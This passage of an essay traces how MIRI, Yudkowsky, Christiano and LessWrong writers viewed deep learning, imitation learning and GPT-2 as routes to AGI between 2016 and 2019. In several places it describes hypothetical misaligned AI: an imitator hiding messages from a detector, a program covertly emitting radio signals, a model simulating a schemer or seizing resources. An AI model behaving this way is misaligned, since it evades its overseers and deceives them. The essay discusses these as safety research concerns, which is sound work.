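A year later, MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its senior staff now thought AGI was more likely to come soon. It cited growing excitement and funding, leading laboratories openly aiming for AGI, and clearer signs that such laboratories could make money. Its most technical reason was that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had gone within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest.

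AlphaGo led MIRI to lower its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other fields. MIRI did not consider AlphaGo's design a great conceptual advance, but it was struck by how few obstacles DeepMind had met in applying existing techniques and plenty of computing power to such a hard game. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2011 that about ten major insights were missing. MIRI gave no new number in 2017, but it had moved towards thinking that existing methods could go further.

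The change in timelines was moderate. MIRI's researchers did not agree on a date, and their combined estimate still put a medium-to-high probability on there being no AGI by 2035. The shorter timelines also led MIRI to put more weight on AGI that shared various features with the machine learning of the day, presumably because there was less time to invent something else. The word "features" is vague enough that Byrnes could accept the statement now, since the brain-like AI he expects would also be a learning system.

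Soares forecast only "limited" progress, the lowest mark on his five-point scale, for MIRI's 2017 research in the two categories that contained most of its machine learning agenda. MIRI could therefore think machine learning was more likely to lead to AGI while expecting to publish little about how to make it safe.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky warned against confidence that AGI was far away. The title refers to an experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm helps by making it socially acceptable to react, and that no event would do the same for AGI.

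One of Yudkowsky's examples involved Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't determine the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. He recalled a conference panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. One replied that programs then got 50 to 60 percent of Winograd schemas right, hardly better than guessing, and would not reach 80 or 90 percent. Yudkowsky wrote that researchers made an unexpected advance a few months later, although it fell short of 80 percent.

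The panellist's prediction held up, but not for long. GPT-2 scored about 71 percent in February 2019, and GPT-3 reached nearly 90 percent the next year. Yudkowsky used the story to warn experts against overconfidence in their forecasts, so we learn little from it about where he thought language programs would lead. His choice of example suggests at most that he thought progress on language had something to do with AGI.

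### What Yudkowsky told Sam Harris

In a podcast interview with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, Yudkowsky made the remark from these years that sounds most like a dismissal of deep learning. According to MIRI's transcript, *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* (2018), he said the deepest difficulty was how to get a sufficiently advanced AI to do anything at all, and that current methods for this "do not seem to me to scale to general intelligence".

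If he was talking about ability, he meant that deep learning would stop short of AGI. An example later in the passage somewhat supports this reading. He said that AlphaZero plays Go when its developers train it to, but does not reflect on itself, has no general model of the world and does not operate in new contexts.

If he was talking about control, he meant that developers might create a general intelligence with such methods but could not make it do what they wanted. Most of the passage supports this reading. Yudkowsky compared natural selection with gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors spread their genes, and it eventually produced a generally intelligent species. But people do not explicitly aim to spread their genes. They have hundreds of other goals, and many people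 use contraception.

Yudkowsky then imagined somebody optimising a sufficiently complicated neural network for some task until it became a general intelligence, which he said would have no explicit goal of doing the task. He expected the same of any general intelligence produced by methods that looked like the AI of the time. The argument has a point only if gradient descent could produce a general intelligence. On this reading, developers can control a system like AlphaZero because it is narrow and no smarter than they are.

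Yudkowsky also restated the point a few sentences later as "Our current methods of alignment do not scale". Bensinger quoted the passage in a 2018 online discussion to explain how hard Yudkowsky thought it would be to align an AI with the machine learning tools of the time. The passage is therefore better read as a claim about control. Yudkowsky may also have doubted that deep learning would lead to AGI on its own, but this passage is poor evidence that he did.

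### New foundations in 2018

In November 2018, MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that it was looking for entirely new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent. Soares explained that MIRI wanted AI whose reasoning people could follow, because an AGI built on principles similar to existing systems would be too opaque to align. This reason did not depend on machine learning failing. Soares was not trying to beat machine learning at its own tasks, and he admitted that MIRI's new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

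Soares repeatedly allowed that existing methods might lead to AGI. He thought people could get there by trial and error without understanding intelligence, as evolution had done. He warned of a future in which people reach AGI "via huge amounts of gradient descent" and find that it has the wrong goals. In a footnote, he suggested that descendants of deep learning might be the easiest path to an AGI that nobody can align, and perhaps also to one that people can align. He also discussed what would follow if deep learning were already on the brink of AGI.

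Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason about a game board rather than the whole world. Soares thought this was one reason not to worry that they would take over the world, even if they ran on implausibly large computers. This reason does not obviously apply to a network trained on text, since people write about nearly everything. Soares also said he was confused about what it takes for a system to represent reality, so he had no clear rule for deciding which networks could.

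Some readers thought MIRI held a firmer view than this. One commenter on Bensinger's post about the update, *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), contrasted a "MIRI-ish view", that intelligence possibly needs many fundamental insights, with the view that AGI might need none. The commenter was trying to work out which research to support and did not speak for MIRI.

According to Bensinger's understanding earlier that year, Soares thought that if people got aligned AGI at all, it would most likely combine ordinary, narrow machine learning with parts that did not look like contemporary machine learning. This prediction covers only the cases where alignment succeeds, so we cannot infer from it what Soares expected of AGI in general.

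Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will come from deep learning alone and a 20 percent chance that it will come from a mixed design. They think the AGI has a 2 percent chance of being aligned in the first case and a 50 percent chance in the second. The chance of getting an aligned AGI is then 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6 percent from deep learning and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent from a mixed design. The mixed design accounts for about 86 percent of the total chance of an aligned AGI, even though this person considers deep learning four times as likely to produce AGI.

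### A recollection about symbolic AI

Years later, an online commenter recalled a discussion in a Facebook group from sometime between 2014 and 2017. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky said that the success of deep learning had changed his mind somewhat, but that he still did not think neural networks were the main route to AGI. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky had said he leaned towards symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit symbols and rules, but remembered this less clearly and could not name the group.

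The first part is plausible, given how Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in 2008. The second fits poorly with what he and his colleagues published. He dismissed logic-based AI in 2008. The 2018 research directions came partly from his ideas, and Soares wrote that the researchers were looking for transparent kinds of thinking "without being GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for symbolic AI).

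Another participant in the same discussion recalled a former MIRI employee saying that AlphaGo had surprised Yudkowsky. This is consistent with the reasons MIRI gave in 2017, but it is also hearsay. Even an accurate memory of the Facebook discussion would show only that Yudkowsky doubted neural networks in general, and nobody can now check whether he made an exception for some of them.

### How MIRI's statements compare with the four claims

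The first claim, that current methods in general will not reach AGI, appears only if we take the Harris interview to be about ability. MIRI treated AGI from something like deep learning as a serious possibility in its plans, and gave that possibility more weight in 2017. The second claim, about imitation, appears as a tentative doubt in the 2016 agenda.

MIRI did not make the third or fourth claim in its two announcements of 2016 or its updates of 2017 and 2018. Most of these documents predate the first GPT, which OpenAI published in June 2018, so the omission is little evidence of what MIRI's researchers would have predicted. A MIRI researcher who now gives the detour reply can't cite these plans as an early version of it. The plans don't contradict the reply either, because MIRI said only that AGI might come from methods similar to those in use at the time.

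## What was argued about systems that learn by imitating people, 2015 to 2018

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were already arguing about systems that imitate people when MIRI doubted in 2016 that strict human imitation was practical. Christiano, the gradualist, hoped to build powerful and safe AI out of systems that copy people or seek their approval, and Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail. Training a model to predict the next word is also a way of copying people, so if Yudkowsky believed that copying could never produce AGI, he would naturally have said so in this debate. Much of the debate took place on Arbital, a website he had helped to found, where researchers wrote short pages on AI safety and commented on one another's.

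### Christiano's proposal

Christiano started from what he called a copycat, an AI that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. The attraction, as he explains in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, is that a perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would. But it is also no more capable than the user. Christiano's solution was to let people use AI helpers while they show the copycat what to do. He developed this into a procedure called iterated amplification:

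1. A person tackles a question with many copies of a simple AI assistant, giving each copy part of the work.
2. Engineers train a new AI to produce the group's answers directly, without the person's help and at much lower cost.
3. The person then works with copies of the new AI, and together they answer harder questions.
4. Engineers train another AI on those answers, and the cycle continues.

Christiano calls the group work amplification and the training distillation. If H is the person and Aₙ is the assistant after n rounds, then

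Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

Suppose the first assistant can do an hour of a person's work. A person working for an hour with ten copies of it gets 11 hours of work done. If the next assistant reproduces that team's work perfectly, a person with ten copies of it gets 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 hours done, and the round after that gives 1,111 hours, more than half a year of full-time work. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic holds only if people can divide up any task without loss.

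Engineers could also train the new AI by rewarding it when a person approves of what it does. In a discussion on Arbital, Christiano gave the example of a user who says "paint all the cars pink". The AI would treat this as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, so it would avoid side effects the user would dislike.

Approval has an advantage over copying when the AI lacks some of the person's abilities. Christiano imagined a person who stacks blocks in three seconds but knocks the pile over 5 percent of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot is judged by how often it does the same thing as the person, its best strategy is to knock the blocks over every time, because that matches the person 5 percent of the time and stacking them slowly never does.

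Christiano considered this a fundamental problem with the copycat. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he described a possible remedy in which the person becomes easier to copy, for instance by stacking the blocks slowly too.

### Objections on Arbital

Christiano had a related idea of replacing an AI's human supervisor with the AI's own predictions of what the supervisor would say. Yudkowsky (2015) doubted that most of the AIs people ought to build could predict this reliably at the most critical moments.

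Yudkowsky feared that small errors in predicting people could add up to a catastrophe. Suppose a supervisor objects at random in one round out of a hundred. Silence is the best prediction for any single round, and an AI that always predicts it will be right 99 percent of the time. But over a hundred rounds, the supervisor would object at least once about 63 percent of the time, and the AI would never predict an objection. Yudkowsky's argument was about safety, and he did not claim there was a limit to how well a more powerful AI could predict people.

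Another page, Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, came close to describing how OpenAI would train its language models. It covers two ways of teaching a system to answer questions as a person would. The first uses another system that tries to tell the imitator's answers from a person's, as in MIRI's 2016 agenda. An imitator asked for pictures of cats, for example, might then hide messages in them that the other system cannot detect, which is again a safety problem.

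The second method scores the imitator by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Next-word training uses the same score. The page lists two drawbacks. Engineers cannot easily tell from the score when the system is doing badly in absolute terms. Also, nobody had shown that behaviour that takes little compute to imitate also takes little compute to predict.

Suppose a person picks two very large primes and writes down their product, followed by the primes. A program can imitate this by picking two primes of its own. But a next-word predictor that has seen only the product must factorise it to give the right primes a high probability, and for large enough numbers no known method can do that on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. The concern is how much computation prediction can require, and it does not imply that a system trained this way would fall short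 of general intelligence.

In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Jessica Taylor of MIRI (writing as jessicat, 2016) suggested saving effort by scoring the imitator only on the aspects of human behaviour that matter for the task. She thought it was unclear how safe this would be, since an AI might act dangerously wherever it did the task differently from a person.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much they could learn from early systems. Christiano thought it was an empirical question which safety problems an AI could learn to avoid. Yudkowsky replied on Arbital that he was nervous about whether anyone could test this before the critical stage. Weak systems might have faults that better prediction would later fix, or might do well only because their tests resembled their training. The detour reply includes a similar claim, that we may learn little about AGI from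 today's systems, but Yudkowsky was discussing safety here, not takeoff speed.

### The critique of 2018

In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of iterated amplification, which appeared online that year with Christiano's replies. He doubted that many limited agents could combine into a much more intelligent one. As he understood the plan, engineers could collect enough examples only if each imitated person worked for no more than a day. He asked how a chain of people who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day could invent an advanced method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. He wrote that they might blindly carry out the steps of a program that understood the method, but then their good intentions would not influence what the program did. He was not sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever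 invent fire or the wheel.

This is the closest Yudkowsky came in the critique to saying that imitation cannot reach general intelligence, but he was objecting to the people Christiano proposed to imitate and how little time they would have. He thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. Christiano answered that even people with little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers, and that experiments could help settle the disagreement. The experiments would have to use simpler tasks, since he considered inventing new algorithms far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

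Yudkowsky next objected that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program would need more ability to play Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference than it would need to beat him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Eli, a reader who posted notes on the critique, explained that there are many ways to be as skilled as somebody but very few ways to be indistinguishable from them. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to pass for human under the strictest examination would probably have to be smarter than anyone on Earth, and that a perfect imitator would be a superintelligence.

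This objection is about how much intelligence exact imitation requires, and it is nearly the opposite of claim 2. If perfect imitation takes a superintelligence, then training a system to imitate people ever more exactly pushes it towards superintelligence, as long as the training keeps working. Yudkowsky also thought dangerous AGI might arrive some time before anyone could build an exact imitator. People who accept the detour reply expect useful imitators first and AGI later, from another source. The two views are compatible, because language models are far from exact imitators, but nobody could have derived the detour reply from what Yudkowsky wrote.

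Yudkowsky's remaining objections were about safety. Suppose engineers reward an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can easily check that the program works, but it may also use the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals, and they may never think to check for that. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would not write a program that did this, which is why Yudkowsky found Christiano's thinking exciting. An imitation that only fooled human judges could still do anything they failed to notice. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He planned to use imperfect imitators and have smarter AIs check their work.

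Eli summed up the problem with imperfect imitators: either they aren't very intelligent or they aren't guaranteed to be safe. Yudkowsky similarly predicted that the scheme would "just plain fail" if its builders used weak AIs to imitate people and would kill everyone if they used a superintelligence. By his standard, the scheme would fail if it did not produce a safe AI powerful enough to stop other people's dangerous AIs from destroying the world, so a language model could transform office work and still count as a failure.

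After GPT-3, Christiano argued that progress in language models made Yudkowsky's doubts about imitation look much worse than they had in 2018. He thought inexact imitators would probably do useful work and share people's ordinary sense of right and wrong well before AI became dangerous. Soares replied that the doubts did not yet look much worse to him. Christiano was right about useful work, but Yudkowsky had mainly questioned whether the imitators would stay trustworthy when people combined huge numbers of them into something much smarter, and GPT-3 did not test that.

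### AlphaGo Zero

A few months before the critique, DeepMind had shown with AlphaGo Zero that a program could learn to play Go very well without human examples. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had learned partly from the games of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses these numbers to explore the most promising continuations. The network might give a move a probability of 10 percent, and the search might raise this to 40 if the move turns out to be better than it looked. The program chooses its move using the improved probabilities. Afterwards, the training procedure adjusts the network to bring its probability for that move closer to 40 percent and its estimate of the winner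 closer to the actual result. The next game starts with a slightly better network, which also improves the search.

The network is therefore an imitator too, but it imitates its own play as improved by search. Yudkowsky described this as capability amplification in Christiano's style, with the search as the amplifying step. In the 2018 critique, he pointed out that the rules of Go also determine who has won, which keeps the program improving in the right direction. A group of imitated people would have only its own opinion to judge whether it was improving.

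AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo to that point. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson, who had expected a mind's accumulated content to matter more than its design. People had spent centuries working out how to play Go well, and DeepMind discarded that knowledge and built a better player. Hanson had also expected AI builders to depend on specialised parts from many companies, but a single laboratory had taken the lead with a simpler design.

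Yudkowsky was also struck by how fast Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human player. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such fast progress. He concluded that something that looked like foom could happen even without a self-improving AI.

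Hanson replied that programmers had long used simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and he expected that a system able to do most jobs in the economy would need a complicated combination of tools. His reply was reasonable, since Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

### What the program showed about human data

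AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human examples, but that does not mean a program that learns from human examples will get stuck. The earlier AlphaGo was trained on expert games and then by playing against itself, and it also beat the best human players. So the essay supports the view that AGI may not need human data, but it does not support claim 2.

Go is also unusually easy to learn without other people. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay estimated that AlphaGo Zero practiced on 5 million games, while a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000. The program needed more than a hundred times as much practice as that player, and could get it in three days because it could play against itself very quickly. Clinical trials are far too slow for an AI to learn medicine this way. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and challenged its supporters to write down their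 assumption that an AI could not quickly absorb the facts people had gathered about the world.

Another early commenter argued more directly that general AI would depend on people. Someone who has never been to China knows about it mostly from what others have said or written. The commenter argued that any general AI would be in the same position, so most of its knowledge would have to come from human testimony. This argument was a better guide than the example of Go to how GPT-3 would acquire its knowledge.

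Christiano took a similar view of the later evidence in a 2023 comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger's scorecard of the debate, writing that the AI systems closest to being useful "lean extremely heavily on imitation of human experts". Game-playing programs had been the exception, and he would have given Hanson the win on whether human content matters. Yudkowsky still used the Go result after GPT-3, writing in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that AlphaZero had surpassed all of humanity's knowledge of the game after about a day. Chatbot developers now combine the two kinds of learning, so neither man's example settles what happens when a system surpasses the people it learned from.

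After GPT-3 appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much of the 2017 essay also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that OpenAI had taken a simple, standard design, given it a great deal of computing power, and beaten all sorts of specialised programs. It had then made the model much better simply by making it bigger. He was less sure that OpenAI had pulled far ahead of everyone else, but a year later he estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead.

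He was right about the simple design, but the comparison doesn't extend to human knowledge, which GPT-3 needed. The comparison also creates a problem for the detour reply, because someone who counts GPT-3 as evidence that simple designs can produce sudden gains is treating language models as a guide to AGI, and can't also dismiss their gradual progress as irrelevant.

### Did anyone say that imitation would not be enough?

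According to Christiano, many AI-safety researchers held something like claim 2. He writes in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that they had taken little interest in imitation because it seemed "inherently unscalable beyond human level". He disagreed because the people being copied could use AI themselves.

Christiano didn't name these researchers, so we can't tell whether Yudkowsky was one of them. Their view was also weaker than claim 2. They only ruled out reaching superintelligence by imitation alone, and an AI that copied people perfectly and then stopped improving would still be an AGI. Byrnes now makes a similar argument, that language models are limited to what people already know. That part of the detour reply therefore seems to be older than GPT-3, although the evidence is second-hand.

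Of the statements by named people, Christiano's own comes closest to claim 2. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that engineers already trained most AI systems to copy people, including programs that recognised objects, translated text and transcribed speech. He thought the difficulty with scaling such methods was that they "may simply stop working", and that developers would then replace or augment them. He raised this only as a possibility and didn't say how capable the systems would be by then. He also didn't believe in fast takeoff, so his remark can't show what its proponents predicted.

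Other writers worried more that imitators would work too well. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) responds to six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction. Four of them date from before 2020, including one by Yudkowsky from 2008 and one by Christiano from 2016. Anyone who takes this danger seriously must think imitation training could produce a very capable system.

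No fast-takeoff proponent stated claim 2 in the Arbital pages on imitation, the 2018 critique or the essay on AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky came closest in the critique, where he predicted that weak imitators would fail, but he also argued there that a good enough imitator would be a superintelligence.

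## What was said when GPT-2 appeared, February 2019 to May 2020

GPT-2 gave people who expected a fast takeoff their first chance to judge a language model that could do several tasks nobody had trained it for. OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 that the model "generates coherent paragraphs of text" (quoted in ACM SIGAI 2019). GPT-2 also set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction. For the next 15 months, until GPT-3 appeared, anyone could publicly predict where such models would lead without having seen GPT-3.

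Most outsiders could not try the full model at first. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it released only a smaller version with less than an eighth of the parameters. Writers on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, experimented with this version. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) lists several of their analyses and notes that they all relied on the smaller version.

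### Tests of the small model

In *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, LessWrong user jimrandomh tested whether the small model could tell good things from bad. The prompt contained 20 answered questions, such as "Is humour good? Yes." and "Is hopelessness good? No.", followed by one without an answer. The model could not do the task.

The first GPT was about the same size as the small GPT-2, yet it had usually judged film reviews correctly. The two results are compatible, since the small GPT-2 was tested on single nouns rather than whole reviews. But it may have failed partly because the question-and-answer format did not suit it. It would have been a mistake to conclude that language models could not learn from examples in a prompt, because GPT-3 did learn from them the following year.

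In the second experiment, jimrandomh gave the model part of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and it continued with lines of the form "Moloch in X!". To jimrandomh, the question was whether the model had picked up this pattern from the prompt or memorised the poem in training. It had memorised the poem. Neither experiment led to a forecast about AGI, but both show how hard it was in 2019 to tell what a language model had learnt.

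### Could a later version become superintelligent?

Some LessWrong users expected a great deal from GPT-2's successors. Gurkenglas's *Implications of GPT-2* (2019) suggested a Turing test in which a language model would write one side of a conversation and a human judge would write the other, trying to tell whether the model was a person. If the model passed, it could stand in for a person, and people could then set up a large group of artificial AI-safety researchers who consulted one another, much as in Christiano's plan for combining many copies of an assistant.

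Gurkenglas thought the intelligence would come from predicting intelligent people. Training rewards a model for learning to tell how clever a writer is, because this helps it predict what comes next in the text. If it learns this badly, it will only sound as if it is trying to be profound. Gurkenglas therefore considered a future GPT a possible "source of superintelligence", which opposes claim 3.

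Another participant doubted that GPT-2 could do even simple formal reasoning and predicted that it would fail to complete "if we sort the list [3,1,2,2] we get [1,". Somebody tried this on the small model, and most of the resulting lists were sorted. The sceptic became less confident but pointed out that "2,3" may be more common online than "3,2". They then proposed a harder problem, finding the median of five small numbers, and predicted that GPT-2 would get it wrong at least one time in five.

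Even that prediction depended on how people used the model. The user's software normally picks the next piece of text at random, weighted by GPT-2's probabilities. If the model gives the correct median a probability of 80 percent, it will answer wrongly one time in five. Software that always picks the most likely answer would get the same question right every time.

The sceptic in the thread had made an exception for problems that appeared in the training data "but with different labels". A critic later accused the sceptic of moving the goalposts, and after May 2020 cited GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic. They disagreed about what the exception covered. The sceptic counted "X+1=2" and "Y+1=2" as the same problem with different labels, but not "1+1" and "1+2". The critic had read the phrase more broadly, and nobody had settled its meaning beforehand. In any case, the sceptic was predicting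 what GPT-2 could do, not what language models could become.

### The argument that GPT-2 was neutral or good

In another LessWrong thread, people discussed whether GPT-2 brought dangerous AI closer. One commenter offered a simple argument that it did no harm:

1. Either people can radically improve GPT-2 or they can't.
2. If they can, the improved model can help researchers make AI safe.
3. If they can't, GPT-2 is not important for AGI.
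4. So GPT-2 is either good or neutral.

To illustrate the second step, the commenter imagined giving a superhuman language model the words "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is". Someone objected that the model would continue with whatever an average internet user considers brilliant. The commenter suggested a prompt in which the speaker has won the highest prizes in computing and mathematics. Another option was to list several famous problems with their solutions and end with the unsolved one. OpenAI later used worked examples in much the same way to get GPT-3 to do new tasks.

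The second step is the weakest, because a model good enough to help with safety research could also help people build dangerous AI faster. Some participants thought the model itself might be dangerous. One argued that a system able to answer complicated technical questions must have a model of the world and of itself, and might seize resources to answer them better. Others replied that a language model only chooses words, just as Deep Blue only chooses chess moves and would not take over the world even with unlimited computing power. A defender of language models admitted one serious counterargument, that a very capable model might have to run something like a schemer inside itself to predict what a scheming person would write.

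The third step resembles claim 3 but is conditional. The commenter did not say whether the condition was true, and so ruled nothing out. The commenter also did not address whether a radically improved GPT-2 would lead to AGI or would only be a useful tool while AGI came from other research.

Another participant in this thread did distinguish language models from AI capable of foom. This person thought that an AI capable of foom would have to understand itself as part of the world it acts on, and that someone would need to solve the theoretical problems this raises, which MIRI's researchers call "embedded agency". The participant did not think anyone needed to solve them to build a language model, "even a superintelligent language model".

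This comment is recognisably an early version of the detour reply, and it predates GPT-3. Unlike Byrnes's later version, it sets no limit on what language models can know or answer. It also doesn't predict that they will become common products. The participant called themselves a novice speculating about things they did not understand well, so the comment can't be taken as the view of leading fast-takeoff proponents. But it shows that the idea was available to anyone on LessWrong who wanted to defend it.

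The same thread includes an example of how weak the small model was. When a participant asked the model to explain why somebody had let an AI out of its box, it produced a rambling story in which the AI was a "giant, giant man-eating monster" and also a human being. It would have been hard to predict from that story that people would soon use such programs at work.

### What MIRI published

MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019), sent 11 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, does not mention the model. It quotes Yudkowsky on what he called conservatism, which means keeping an AI close to cases it already knows. For example, a conservative system trained to design bridges of up to 100 metres would design one of 80 metres but not one of 2,000. Yudkowsky called this "one of the few areas modern ML can explore" that might carry over directly to serious AGI safety. He named transparency and resistance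 to deliberate attacks as two others.

He was implying that most research on the machine learning of the day would not carry over, but the quotation isn't enough to tell what he thought of language models. He may have expected AGI to be a different kind of system. But he had also argued in his debate with Christiano that weak systems have different faults from powerful ones, which would be reason enough for the remark even if AGI grew directly out of existing methods.

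The next month, MIRI reported in its newsletter that GPT-2 "shows meaningful progress on a wide variety of language tasks". It quoted OpenAI's reasons for withholding the model and linked to several discussions of the decision, but gave no opinion on whether the progress brought AGI closer. The newsletter was mostly a list of links with a sentence or so about each, so readers would not have expected a forecast.

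In May 2019, MIRI published a review of its work in 2018. The review does not mention GPT-2 or language models either, but it covers the year before GPT-2 appeared. One of the forthcoming MIRI publications it lists is a paper on how a system might learn to pursue goals other than those its training rewards. The paper was about advanced machine learning and two of its authors had ties to MIRI, so people at MIRI were still interested in what machine learning might become.

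That November, the MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that the ideas in that paper were extremely important and had clarified his worries about powerful machine-learning systems. He also said he would probably not work on AI safety if he thought the chance of AGI within 50 years was below 30 percent. He was not speaking for MIRI, and he warned that many of his beliefs differed substantially from his colleagues'.

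*AN #80*, the January 2020 issue of a digest of AI-safety research called the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives a second-hand report of MIRI's view that "prosaic AGI alignment is probably impossible", which it contrasts with Christiano's optimism. Prosaic AGI is AGI that people build with roughly the methods they already have. The quoted view is that people probably cannot make such an AGI safe, which does not imply that they cannot build one.

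The two newsletters and the review contain no prediction by Yudkowsky about language models. He may have made one on social media or in conversation.

### Why MIRI's silence is hard to read

MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research three months before GPT-2 appeared. In its November 2018 update, it announced that results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually because doing so would improve safety in some specific way. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, who thought the experiment would at least show what happens when an AI research group keeps most of its work private. OpenAI then held back GPT-2, and journalists at The Verge discussed the two decisions together.

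*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) explained the risk of publishing by comparing two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper limit instead of a single rounded number, makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers more powerful. But probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which of the two a better theory of safe AI would resemble.

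Soares also thought researchers worked better in private. Some had been avoiding whole lines of thought for fear of finding something dangerous that they would then have to publish. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats where everyone agreed to keep ideas secret, they reported that they could think more freely. The drawbacks he expected were less outside criticism and more difficulty attracting researchers and donors.

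The policy visibly affected what MIRI published. Scott Garrabrant, who led part of MIRI's research, had predicted how much progress its published work of 2018 would contain. He predicted a 3, for "modest" progress on the institute's scale, in research on how an AI can model a world that it is part of, but the published work rated only a 1. MIRI explained that more of the research had stayed private than he expected, and warned readers not to take the scores as a measure of its overall progress. Garrabrant made no new predictions for 2019 because he could not tell how much MIRI would publish.

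Strictly speaking, this policy did not forbid researchers from saying that GPT-2 was a dead end. MIRI (2018) described it in a newsletter as nondisclosure "on new results". Shlegeris answered questions in public for days, although he said he could not answer many about his own technical work.

But the reasons for the policy could also make researchers cautious about sharing opinions. A researcher who thought language models would lead to AGI might keep quiet to avoid encouraging people to build them. One who thought they would not, and knew why, might worry that explaining would point others to a better design. Soares had also written that MIRI was no longer trying to influence the wider field, so its staff had less reason to comment on other people's models.

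An example with invented numbers illustrates how much caution about publishing weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a certain researcher considers language models a dead end. If such a sceptic would publish that opinion 60 percent of the time, and we search and find nothing, the chance that the researcher is a sceptic falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 percent. If caution lowers the chance of publishing to 10 percent, the same failed search only lowers the figure to about 47 percent.

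A critic can fairly answer that someone who kept a correct prediction private cannot claim credit for it, because they did not risk being publicly wrong.

### Jessica Taylor on short timelines

Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine learning agenda before leaving the institute, complained about secrecy of this kind in a 2019 essay. She described an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but said many of its reasons were too dangerous to reveal. A colleague of hers had called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it. Taylor added that a respected person in AI safety had once discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments on when AGI would come, saying that people who thought them through might build it sooner. If she was right, the reluctance to publish research results had extended to forecasts.

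Taylor argued mainly that money and status push people to predict AGI too early. The head of the Human Brain Project had promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave the project more than a billion euros. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project set out to build intelligent machines, and some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat it posed to get money from the US government. Taylor thought people in AI faced the same pressures in 2019, but that most of them weren't consciously lying.

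The essay contains little about what deep learning can or can't do. Taylor referred readers to Gary Marcus, a critic of the method, and quoted his view that it lacked ways of representing causes and making logical inferences. She wrote that she would have produced a very different essay, or none, if she had found merit in the technical arguments for early AGI. So she leaned towards claim 1, but only for the next 20 years. She doubted that AGI would come in that time but said she was not certain.

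One of her qualifications points toward claim 4. She said she was not denying that deep learning would substantially change the world within 20 years through narrow AI (systems that do particular jobs). Her doubts about AGI were therefore compatible with a great deal of useful AI. But she allowed for this without predicting it, and the essay doesn't mention language models.

This essay also does not show that she was a fast-takeoff proponent. She was writing about when AGI would arrive, not how quickly it would then improve. Someone could expect AGI in 2100 and still think it would become superintelligent within a week. Her years at MIRI do not settle the matter either, because its researchers disagreed about much else.

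### What Byrnes thought in 2019

Byrnes now thinks "real AGI" will probably not be a foundation model, a category that includes language models. His view was noticeably different in 2019, when he was writing about AI safety alongside a full-time job.

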